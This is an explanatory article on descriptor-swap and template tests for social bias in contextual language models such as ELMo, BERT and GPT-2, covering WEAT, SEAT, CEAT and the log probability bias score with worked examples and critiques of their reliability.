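# Template and descriptor-swap tests for bias in contextual language models, and their limits

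## Contextual language models and the idea of a swap test

A descriptor-swap test checks for social bias in a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to words and can use them to write text. The tester writes a sentence about a person, changes only the word that marks the person's group, and compares what the model does with the two versions. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the openings "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" to GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. GPT-2 continued the first with a job as a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart and the second with work as a prostitute. A single pair of continuations could differ by chance, so for their analysis Sheng and colleagues generated 500 for each group in each of two contexts, one about jobs and one about the respect a person enjoys.

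A swap test can compare more than generated text. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a tester can extract the embeddings and calculate whether "woman" in a given sentence lies closer to "nurse" than "man" does. Before GPT-2 writes anything, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so the tester can also compare how likely "nurse" is after "The woman worked as a" and after "The man worked as a". If the model classifies or scores text instead of generating it, the tester can compare its decisions.

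The same sentences can be used for more than one of these readings. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) built HolisticBias, a collection of sentences such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." They computed how probable the sentences were under several language models, collected chatbots' replies to them, and recorded which of the sentences a classifier flagged as offensive. The title comes from a chatbot's reply to a user who had introduced herself as a woman who is hard of hearing.

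### Why a word needs a sentence

The standard word embeddings of the mid-2010s were static. A program such as word2vec or GloVe processed a large body of text and gave each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers), with words that appear in similar contexts placed near one another. A tester could simply look up the vector for "woman" in a table. The drawback was that all the meanings of a word shared one vector. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "stick", which has the same vector in "a stick" and "let's stick to".

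*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from the whole sentence. The paper compares ELMo with GloVe on the word "play". In GloVe, its nearest neighbours were verbs and nouns such as "played", "game" and "football", mostly related to sport. ELMo matched "play" in a baseball report with a sentence about another athlete's all-round play, and "play" in a sentence about a Broadway contract with a sentence about actors.

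A contextual language model represents a word differently depending on the text around it. ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 all do this, as do today's chat models. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the embeddings of the same word across sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get at some bacon. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's embeddings in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The embeddings of words like "the" and "of" were among those that varied most, although these words have hardly any separate meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation is driven by the variety of contexts in which a word appears, rather than by its ambiguity.

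A contextual model has no table of final word embeddings in which a tester can look up "woman", so the tester must first choose the rest of the sentence. Entering the word alone is still a choice of context, because a single word is effectively a very short sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats single words this way.

### Filling a blank and predicting the next word

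How a tester can use the sentence depends on how the model was trained. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, using a version of the cloze test, an exercise in which pupils fill in missing words. They picked out 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. BERT is therefore a masked model and can predict the missing word in a sentence with a blank. For "___ is a doctor", Delobelle and colleagues report that the original BERT gives "He" a probability of 62% and "She" 32%.

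In that example the group word fills the blank, but the tester can also leave it visible and hide another word. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) does this with ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text. The test sentences come from hospital discharge summaries and caregivers' notes, and each describes how a patient behaved. The audit replaces a white male reference patient with patients of other groups and records how the probability of a behavioural or evaluative word changes.

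GPT-2 and the chat models that came after it are autoregressive, meaning they predict the next word from all the words before it. A tester can therefore use a template that ends with the blank, such as "The woman worked as ___". When the blank comes first, as in "___ worked as a nurse", the model has no earlier text to predict from, so the tester has to write out both complete sentences and compare their probabilities. ELMo falls between the two types, combining a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one.

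Chat models make the test simpler, because a tester can ask one in plain words to fill the blank. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence, and collected 300,000 responses. The models' choices were consistently biased by the name's gender, age, popularity and race, most strongly by gender.

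### The parts of a test

A template is a fixed sentence with one or more blanks. A descriptor is a word or phrase that signals a person's group. It can be a group term, which names the group outright ("woman", "Deaf", "Asian-American"), or a personal name such as "Latisha" or "Katie", which only suggests it. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, give "Kate" and "woman" as alternative ways to represent femininity. Using sentences widened the choice of descriptors. May and colleagues note that African Americans, for example, have no common single-word group term, so testers of static embeddings had to use names. A descriptor swap replaces one descriptor with another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Here, "probe" means any test that turns templates or swaps into a bias score.

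Many probes need two sets of vocabulary. Target words stand for the groups under comparison, such as male and female names. Attribute words are those the tester suspects may be associated with one group more than another, such as career and family words, or pleasant and unpleasant ones. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a template with a slot for each, with "he" or "she" in the first and "programmer" in the second. The terms can be confusing at first, because the "target" is the group rather than the trait or job that the model might associate with it.

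Templates vary greatly in how much context they give. May and colleagues wrote sentences such as "This is ___" and "___ is here", which they call semantically bleached because they carry almost no meaning beyond the inserted word. They wanted to measure what a model associates with the word itself rather than with the contexts where it usually appears. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) uses a much more detailed scenario, in which the model has decided to hire Candidate A and must rate the candidate on 100 statements from a personality questionnaire, using a six-point scale. Only the candidate's sex changes. The prompt has the same structure in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Some testers instead collect real sentences that contain the word. Husse and Spitz, for example, drew 10,000 Reddit comments for each word they tested.

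Researchers also classify bias measures as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic measure uses the model's embeddings or word probabilities. An extrinsic measure uses the model's performance on a task, usually after fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples of that task. Delobelle and colleagues describe a typical case in which the model predicts people's professions from their biographies. The bias score is the difference between men and women in how often the model identifies a profession correctly.

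The distinction dates from models whose internal representations anyone could inspect. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, observe that it does not carry over simply to large chat models, because the companies behind many of them keep those representations closed. For closed models, researchers can only vary the prompt and compare the answers. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used this method to test eleven models on setting the priority of emergency calls. It used 15 pairs of scenarios in two languages and ran each version 30 times, for a total of 19,800 decisions. The swaps varied religious appearance, gender and race.

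### From reaction times to sentences

Measuring bias through pairs of concepts comes from psychology. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the implicit association test, in which a person sorts words by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. For example, the left key might be for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In a later round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words instead. They interpreted faster sorting in the earlier round as a sign that the person associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects. The same procedure tests racial associations when the names of Black and white Americans replace the flowers and insects.

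Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test to static embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test, measures how close two words are in the vector space instead of how quickly a person pairs them. Narayanan explained this substitution in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Using GloVe vectors, the researchers reproduced every result from psychology that they tried. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, as were European-American names compared with African-American ones, and male names were closer to career words than female names were. The vectors also reflected facts about the world, since closeness to feminine words alone accurately predicted the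 share of American workers who were women in each of 50 occupations.

Caliskan and colleagues' test compared word embeddings and relied on each word having a single vector. In 2018, soon after that work was published, ELMo and BERT introduced embeddings that vary with a word's context. May and colleagues adapted the test by putting the old word lists into templates, so that "Katie" became "This is Katie" and "love" became "There is love", and comparing the embeddings of whole sentences. Kurita and colleagues used BERT's probabilities instead. BERT had been trained to fill in blanks, so they had it fill the blank in "___ is a programmer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings to continue, so by the end of 2019 researchers had applied templates to embeddings, probabilities and generated text.

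### Thousands of sentences and no labels

Swaps that compare decisions had started slightly earlier. The format spread because a few short templates can produce thousands of sentences, as the best-known early collection shows. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote eleven templates, each with a blank for a person that could be filled with any of 40 first names or 20 phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Seven of the templates also had a blank for one of 20 emotion words, so each produced 1,200 sentences. The other four, among them "___ has two children", produced 60 each. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the resulting 8,640 sentences to examine 219 entries to a competition for programs that rate the emotion in tweets.

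If a program rates "This woman made me feel angry" differently when "man" replaces "woman", the difference is the result, so nobody has to decide how much anger the sentence expresses. A test that uses biographies, by contrast, requires texts about real people and a record of each person's gender and profession. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) identify two advantages of templates. Templates work where no test set with labels for race or gender exists, and a handful of them yields thousands of cases with little effort. One benchmark they describe, for programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another, has a single template and roughly two million sentence pairs.

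Templates also let the tester control what differs between sentences. In ordinary text, sentences about women and sentences about men differ in many ways besides gender. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's collection, each sentence has a counterpart that changes only the person mentioned. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) therefore calls the collection a "stress test rather than a demographic mirror". Its sentences need not reflect how often people write such things, or about whom.

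A collection is also easy to extend. Smith and colleagues began with their own list of descriptors, added related words from dictionaries and embeddings, and then invited more than two dozen people, many of them members of the groups in question, to correct and add to it. The resulting 594 descriptors, combined with 26 templates and a list of nouns such as "grandmother", produce 459,758 sentences, or about 770 per descriptor.

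## Measuring association between embeddings

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, as a single number, how much closer one group's words are to a set of attributes than another group's words are. Caliskan and colleagues designed it for static embeddings. The later tests for BERT and GPT-2 use almost the same formulas and differ mainly in which vectors they compare.

### The formulas

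WEAT needs four sets of words. X and Y are target words in equal numbers, such as male names and female names. A and B are attribute words, such as career words and family words. The measure of closeness between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{w\cdot a}{\|w\|\,\|a\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each target word gets an association score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

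$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word lies closer to A. The attribute words stay the same throughout a test, so s(w) can stand for s(w,A,B). The test statistic T adds up the scores in X and subtracts the scores in Y:

$$T(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

A difference between two small sets of words could be an accident of which words are in them. To check, the tester puts all the target words together, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these regroupings that beat the real grouping:

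$$p=\Pr_i\big[T(X_i,Y_i)>T(X,Y)\big]$$

This test is one-sided, so it can detect that male names lie closer to career words. If female names lie closer instead, the p-value will be high however strong the association is.

The effect size d takes the average score in X, $\bar{s}_X$, subtracts the average score in Y, $\bar{s}_Y$, and divides the result by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

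$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The maximum possible d is 2.0, according to an earlier draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016).

### A worked example

The cosines in this example are invented. X is John and Paul, Y is Amy and Joan, A is "salary" and "office", and B is "home" and "wedding".

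| Name | salary | office | home | wedding | Mean with A | Mean with B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Joan | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The test statistic is (0.20 + 0.10) − (−0.10 + 0.00) = 0.40. The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.129, so d = 0.20 / 0.129, or about 1.55.

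By the usual convention that is a very large effect, but four names provide little evidence. They can be assigned to two labelled pairs in only six ways, and the real grouping gives the highest statistic, 0.40. If the real grouping is included in the count of groupings that reach 0.40, p is 1/6, or about 0.17. With eight names on each side, as in the actual career test, there are 12,870 groupings, and p can fall below 0.0001.

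In this example, d would still be 1.55 if every score were a tenth as large, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Adding 0.2 to every cosine with a career word would not change d either, although all four names would then lie closer to career than to family. *ML-EAT* (2024) criticizes WEAT because quite different patterns of association can produce the same d. A high d means that the two groups' scores hardly overlap, but not that the gap is wide or that the groups lean in opposite directions. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also criticizes WEAT, citing a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst that it systematically overestimates bias.

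### What the original test found

Most words have several meanings, so the cosine between any two of them is a noisy measure. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore represented each concept by a set of words, and took every set from an existing psychological study. They dropped the African-American names that were too rare in the GloVe training text, along with the same number of European-American names chosen at random.

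For flowers, insects and pleasantness, Caliskan and colleagues obtained a d of 1.50 from GloVe, against 1.35 in the original experiment with people. For European-American and African-American names it was 1.41, against 1.17. For male and female names with career and family words it was 1.81, against 0.72. The last pair does not show that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people, because the two numbers measure different things. The human d depends on the variation among about 39,000 people. In the GloVe test the subjects are words, as Caliskan and colleagues note, so d depends on the variation among sixteen names.

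The choice of pleasant and unpleasant words also affected the result. Caliskan and colleagues took a set of names from a field experiment in which employers had invited applicants with European-American names to interview 50% more often than applicants with African-American names and the same résumés. With 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, the effect size d was 1.50. With a later list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it was 1.28. Both effects are large, so the conclusion did not depend on the list in this case.

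### Putting the words into sentences

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the same formulas to vectors that represent whole sentences. May and colleagues had to get one vector per sentence from models that produce one per word. For BERT, they used the vector at the special marker that starts its input. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, they used the vector of the last word, and for ELMo they averaged the vectors of all the words.

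They put each name into eight templates, including "That is ___", "___ is there" and "The person's name is ___". They put nouns such as "caress" into others, producing sentences like "Caresses are things." Because these "bleached" templates carry little meaning, any difference between the vectors should come from the inserted words. This assumes that wording that means little to a human reader also has little effect on the model's vectors, which may not hold for sentences people rarely write, such as the one about caresses.

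May and colleagues tested seven encoders, from a simple average of GloVe vectors to the large version of BERT. They repeated several of Caliskan and colleagues' tests, replacing names with group terms or group terms with names, and found significant associations more often with names. They also added tests for two stereotypes that are hard to study with single words.

One test is for the "angry black woman" stereotype. It compares names common among white women, such as Molly and Claire, with names common among Black women, such as Keisha and Imani. One set of attributes includes words like "loud", "hostile" and "domineering", and the other includes words like "calm", "kind" and "submissive".

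The other is a double bind that psychologists had found in evaluations of women at work. People rated a woman as less likable than a man in the same position when she had clearly succeeded in a job seen as male, and as less competent when her success was uncertain. For the likability test, May and colleagues wrote "___ is an engineer with superior technical skills" and measured its closeness to sentences such as "The engineer is abrasive." For competence, they shortened the template to "___ is an engineer." These templates are unbleached because the stereotype depends on the job. Bleached versions with the same names served as controls.

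The table gives d for a selection of the sentence tests. Positive values are in the direction of the stereotype, and bold marks results that remained significant at the 0.01 level after correcting for multiple tests. The table omits ELMo because Husse and Spitz later found a coding error in its original scores.

| Test | GloVe average | GenSen | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | **1.56** | **1.22** | **0.81** | **0.62** |
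| European-/African-American names, pleasantness | **0.52** | **0.97** | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career and family | **1.74** | **1.63** | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Angry black woman, names | **0.62** | **1.05** | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Double bind, competence, bleached | **0.79** | **0.83** | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Double bind, competence, engineer | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Double bind, likability, engineer | 0.51 | 0.05 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

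May and colleagues ran so many tests that some would appear significant by chance, so they needed the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.01 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. BERT's effect size of 1.17 for competence was significant before the correction but not after it. The only evidence of a double bind that remained significant came from the bleached controls, in which women's names were closer to incompetence regardless of the job.

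The number of sentences may partly explain this odd outcome for a stereotype about particular jobs. For the GloVe average, a d of 0.79 in the bleached test remained significant after the correction, while a larger d of 0.84 in the engineer test was not significant at all. The engineer test has one sentence per name, or eight for each gender, while the bleached test has eight per name, or 64 for each gender. The permutation test treats the bleached sentences as separate items, although sentences about the same name, such as Donna, are not independent evidence about women. The bleached p-values are therefore probably too small if used to draw conclusions about women's names in general.

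### Two similar tests with different results

May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models are less biased than the older ones, although they look less biased in the table. This was partly because BERT gave different results on two tests that should have agreed. One test compares mathematics and art words with male and female terms, and the other does the same with science and art words. Both use word lists of the same size and draw on the same stereotype about academic subjects. In sentences, the GloVe average gave a p-value of 0.00001 on both tests, while BERT gave 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science.

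The lower p-value is the smallest that SEAT can produce, so BERT had the strongest possible result on one test and no significant result on a nearly identical one. When there are more than 100,000 possible regroupings, the program samples 99,999 of them and counts one more as a success, so the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 100,000.

GenSen, which May and colleagues describe as a sentence-to-vector model, and GPT both showed the association with science that BERT lacked, but not the association with mathematics that BERT had. The p-values for GenSen were 0.12 for mathematics and 0.001 for science, and those for GPT were 0.89 and 0.0001. These results do not fit the explanation that mathematics simply has a more masculine association than science in the text that such models learn from.

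May and colleagues concluded that the sets of sentences do not each represent a single coherent concept to the encoder. WEAT's formulas depend on that coherence because they average over a set of words assumed to be interchangeable examples of "science" or "female". The researchers suggested that the templates might not be as bleached as intended, because some are more common than others and the inserted words interact with them. Another possible cause is that cosine is a poor measure of similarity for these models, which would also explain the erratic results on single words. Kurita and colleagues found similar inconsistencies with cosines and used BERT's word probabilities instead.

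### Using the vector of the inserted word

*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) uses SEAT's templates and formulas but replaces the sentence vector with the vector of the inserted word alone. For "This is Katie", it uses the vector for "Katie" as it appears in that sentence. Tan and Celis reasoned that a vector for the whole sentence mixes in the rest of the template and can hide an association.

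How much context a word's vector reflects depends on the model. In "Katie is here", BERT's vector for "Katie" also reflects the two words that follow. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the rest of this template doesn't affect its vector for "Katie".

Tan and Celis compared word vectors and sentence vectors across six contextual models. At least one of the two gave a significant result in 93 cases. Both did in only 35 of these, while only the word vector did in 34 and only the sentence vector did in 24. Tan and Celis took this as a reason to use both kinds. It is also a reason to distrust either kind alone, since a tester who used only word vectors would have missed about a quarter of the associations, and one who used only sentence vectors would have missed just over a third.

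The choice between sentence and word vectors can even reverse a finding about overlapping groups. Tan and Celis compared the names of white men with those of Black men, white women and Black women in turn, to see whether being both Black and female brought a larger disadvantage in pleasantness. With sentence vectors from the base version of BERT, the comparison with Black women had the largest effect (d = 1.48, against 0.94 for Black men and 0.14 for white women). With word vectors from the same model, the comparison with Black men had the largest effect (d = 0.85, against 0.42 for Black women and −0.59 for white women). In the study's other results, the comparison with Black women had the largest effect of the three whenever it was significant.

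Tan and Celis also reported that none of the negative effect sizes was significant, although some were large. GPT's d on the likability test with engineers was −1.57, which means that women's names lay closer to likable words. Tan and Celis used a one-sided p-value, which cannot detect associations against the stereotype, so the lack of significance does not show that such associations are weak or rare.

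### Pooling thousands of natural sentences

Both versions of SEAT depend on a few templates, and an association can appear in one context and disappear in another. In an example from *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020), BERT filled the blank in "Men excel in ___" with "science" and in "Women excel in ___" with "sports". When the sentence was about what a man or a woman is known for, it predicted "wit" for both.

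The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) replaces templates with sentences from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. It extracts a vector for each target or attribute word from each collected sentence that contains the word. It then picks one vector at random for every word and calculates an ordinary WEAT effect size. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 effect sizes for the same word lists in different contexts.

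To combine them, Guo and Caliskan used a random-effects model from meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The model allows the true effect to vary from one context to another and estimates how much it varies, whereas a fixed-effects model assumes that every draw estimates the same true effect.

Each draw i has an effect size $d_i$ and a within-sample variance $V_i$, for which CEAT uses the square of the standard deviation in the formula for d. The calculation begins with provisional weights $W_i = 1/V_i$ and measures how much the effect sizes disagree:

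$$Q=\sum W_i d_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum W_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum W_i}$$

If the draws differed only by chance, Q would be about N − 1, where N is the number of draws. Any excess counts as real variation between contexts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{Q-(N-1)}{c},\qquad c=\sum W_i-\frac{\sum W_i^2}{\sum W_i}$$

If Q is below N − 1, this variance is set to zero. Each draw then gets a final weight that reflects both sources of variation, and the combined effect size (CES) is the weighted average:

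$$v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}},\qquad \text{CES}=\frac{\sum v_i d_i}{\sum v_i}$$

The standard error of the CES is $\sqrt{1/\sum v_i}$. The p-value is calculated from the ratio of the CES to its standard error. It is two-sided this time, so CEAT can detect associations in either direction.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three draws give effect sizes of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.04. Each provisional weight is 25, Q is 8 and c is 50, so the variance between contexts is (8 − 2) / 50 = 0.12. Each final weight is 1 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 6.25. The CES is 0.6, its standard error is 0.23, and p is about 0.009. With 10,000 draws spread over the same range, the CES could still be 0.6, but the standard error would be below 0.005 and p would be close to zero.

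The tester decides how many draws to make, and with enough draws almost any nonzero average becomes significant. This is why nearly all the p-values that Guo and Caliskan report are below 10⁻³⁰. When they reduced the number of draws from 10,000 to 1,000, five tests were no longer significant, although every combined effect size changed by less than 0.1. The p-value also covers only the variation in contexts. Every draw uses the same names and attribute words, so making more draws gives no more evidence about whether a result would hold for other names.

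The combined effect sizes for four of the tests were:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European-/African-American names, pleasantness | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male/female names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Guo and Caliskan concluded that ELMo was the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least. They linked this to how strongly each model adapts a word's vector to its context, because a word whose vector varies more between sentences has weaker general associations. But GPT-2 also had the widest spread of effect sizes. If a model has strong associations in opposite directions in different sentences, its average effect size could be near zero, but a user would still encounter bias in any one of those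 sentences.

The first two rows give another reason for doubt. They test harmless associations that hardly anyone disputes. For GPT-2, the first is barely present and the second is reversed, with weapons closer to pleasant words than musical instruments are. If the method cannot detect the common preference for musical instruments over weapons in GPT-2, a low score for racial or gender bias in the same model is weak evidence that the bias is small.

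### Whether a positive result shows more than a negative one

May and colleagues argue that SEAT, like WEAT, can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. A negative result applies only to the words and sentences tested, and only to associations that appear in cosine similarities. They add that the models learned from ordinary human text with no explicit attempt to control bias, so it would be surprising if they had none. Tan and Celis give the same warning about their own results.

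The part of the argument about negative results is sound, as the flower test shows. When May and colleagues gave BERT single words, the effect size d for flowers and insects was only 0.22 and not significant. The d of −0.11 for European-American and African-American names, also from single words, therefore means little, since the test had missed a much more obvious association. With sentences, the test did detect the flower association, so the d of 0.05 for names looks more like real evidence of a weak association. But Tan and Celis ran the same sentence test on the large version of BERT, using May and colleagues' framework, and reported a d of 1.04.

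The claim about positive results is less secure. One example is enough to show that an association exists, while no number of failures can rule it out. BERT's result for mathematics does show that, in those templates, sentences with male terms lay closer to sentences with mathematics words than chance would explain. But people run the test to learn whether BERT associates the concepts of men and mathematics, not just the words tested, and May and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to other words for the same concept. If a result at the limit of what the test can detect does not carry over from mathematics to science, there is little reason to expect it to hold for different mathematics words.

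Appealing to the training text does not justify treating positive and negative results differently either. If the text's origin is strong enough evidence of bias to outweigh a negative result, then a positive result adds little to what the tester already believed. The test would mainly show which associations are strong and in which models, but May and colleagues warn against those comparisons.

CEAT scores can change considerably with the choice of sentences. Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with sentences drawn separately for each model and once with the same sentences for all four. BERT's score for gender and careers fell from 0.92 to 0.41, although the paper describes the differences between the two sets of scores as small. For GPT-2, the test of European-American and African-American names gave −0.19 with one set of sentences and 0.09 with the other. Both had p-values below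 10⁻³⁰, so taking every significant result as evidence of a bias would lead to contradictory conclusions about which group GPT-2 favours.

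## Measuring the probability of words and sentences

Kurita and colleagues turned BERT's predictions for a blank into a measure called the log probability bias score. It compares how much a word like "programmer" raises or lowers the probabilities of "he" and "she".

### The log probability bias score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Write a template that contains a target and an attribute, such as "he is a programmer", and hide the target to get "___ is a programmer".
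2. Read off the probability that the model gives "he" in the blank, $p_{\text{tgt}}$.
3. Hide the attribute too, leaving "___ is a ___", and read off the probability of "he" in the first blank. This is the prior, $p_{\text{prior}}$.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result.

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{she})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

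Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" has a probability of 0.60 in "___ is a programmer" and a prior of 0.50, while "she" has a probability of 0.10 and a prior of 0.20. The probability of "he" is then 1.2 times its prior, and the probability of "she" is half its prior. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.182 and −0.693, and the score is the difference between them, 0.875.

Without the priors, the score would be the logarithm of 0.60/0.10, or 1.79. The correction subtracts 0.92, the logarithm of 0.50/0.20, to account for the advantage "he" had before the sentence mentioned any job. If a job left the two probabilities at 0.50 and 0.20, its score would be zero, although "he" would still be 2.5 times as likely as "she".

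The subtraction works for two groups. For more than two, the software package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes the categorical bias score, which is the variance of the log ratios across the groups.

### Results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues ran five tests from Caliskan and colleagues on BERT, once with cosines and once with the new score. The table gives the effect sizes, and results significant at the 0.01 level are in bold.

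| Test | Cosine | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 0.67 | **0.87** |
| European/African Americans, pleasantness | 1.00 | **0.89** |
| Male/female, career and family | 0.50 | **1.13** |
| Male/female, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | **0.85** |
| Male/female, science and arts | 0.88 | **0.96** |

The association was significant in all five tests with the new score and in none with cosine similarity. The new score also gave consistent results for mathematics and science, for which BERT's sentence embeddings had given very different p-values.

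This comparison overstates the new score's advantage, however. In the second row, the cosine measure produced the larger effect, but it was not significant. BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African-American names, and with so few names even GloVe's association was no longer significant. For the log probability score, Kurita and colleagues replaced the names with "black people" and "white people". Their permutation test also regroups the attribute words, whereas WEAT regroups the target words, as Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BIAS Detection Framework*. The significant result for race is therefore based on many pleasant and unpleasant words but only one term for each group.

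### Good and bad traits both lean male

Kurita and colleagues also applied the score to long lists of words and counted how many had a stronger association with men. These made up 80.0% of 234 positive traits, 78.9% of 292 negative traits, 88.5% of the job titles of the best-paid employees of a county in Maryland, and 84.0% of technology skills.

Nearly 80% of the traits on both the positive and negative lists lean male. The two shares differ by about one percentage point, so there is no sign that BERT associates either gender with better character. Kurita and colleagues conclude that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns. But the correction for prior probabilities should already have removed a general preference, so something else must explain why both shares are so high.

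Both lists probably lean heavily male because of the baseline. If BERT's predictions were consistent, the prior for "he" would be an average of its probabilities given each word that could fill the second blank, weighted by how likely each word is. Words that lower the probability of "he" would have to balance words that raise it, so the balancing words would be missing from these two lists. BERT's predictions with one blank and with two may also be inconsistent. In either case, a share of 80% means little without a comparison. The job titles lean male somewhat more often than the traits do, but Kurita and colleagues had no list of badly paid jobs for comparison. The shares also count tiny and large differences equally.

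### Whether a standing preference for "he" is noise

A model may predict "he" more often only because its training text mentions men more often. Kurita and colleagues subtracted this preference to isolate the effect of the word "programmer". *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that others adopted similar corrections after noticing that models favoured "he" in most templates.

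Dutch has gendered nouns for some professions, so a link between a profession and a pronoun may just be grammar. *FairDistillation* (2022) therefore accepts such links and treats the model's prior preference for male pronouns as the undesirable part. *RobBERT* (2020), which introduced a Dutch model of that name, reports that the model ranked the male pronoun higher in almost all cases, even for professions with a gendered suffix. The model also did this in a control template where the pronoun and the profession did not refer to the same person.

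De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, measure skew and stereotype separately. Skew is a tendency to choose one gender's pronoun overall, and stereotype is a tendency to match pronouns to the gender that dominates a profession. A model that chose "he" for every job would have high skew and no stereotype. They tested sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because ___ was overwhelmed with clients", and tried to reduce skew by dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability in the same sentence with both professions hidden.

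For BERT, the division barely changed either number: skew went from 43.8 to 41.6 points and stereotype from 17.3 to 16.4. For RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and more training, stereotype fell from 32.8 to 12.9 but skew rose from 9.2 to 46.6. After the correction, a model that had leaned slightly female showed a strong male preference. A sentence with its professions hidden evidently still has gender associations, so dividing by its probabilities can add distortion as well as remove it.

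A male default can do harm even if frequency in the training text explains it, because a program that fills in pronouns will write "he" whether the job or the model's prior is responsible. The default can also persist when the sentence contradicts it. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT and found that "she" in a sentence like "She is a plumber" often failed to move the embedding of "plumber" to the female side. The corrected score is the right one for stereotypes about particular jobs, but the uncorrected probabilities better describe what a user will see, so a tester who publishes only the corrected score leaves out part of the result.

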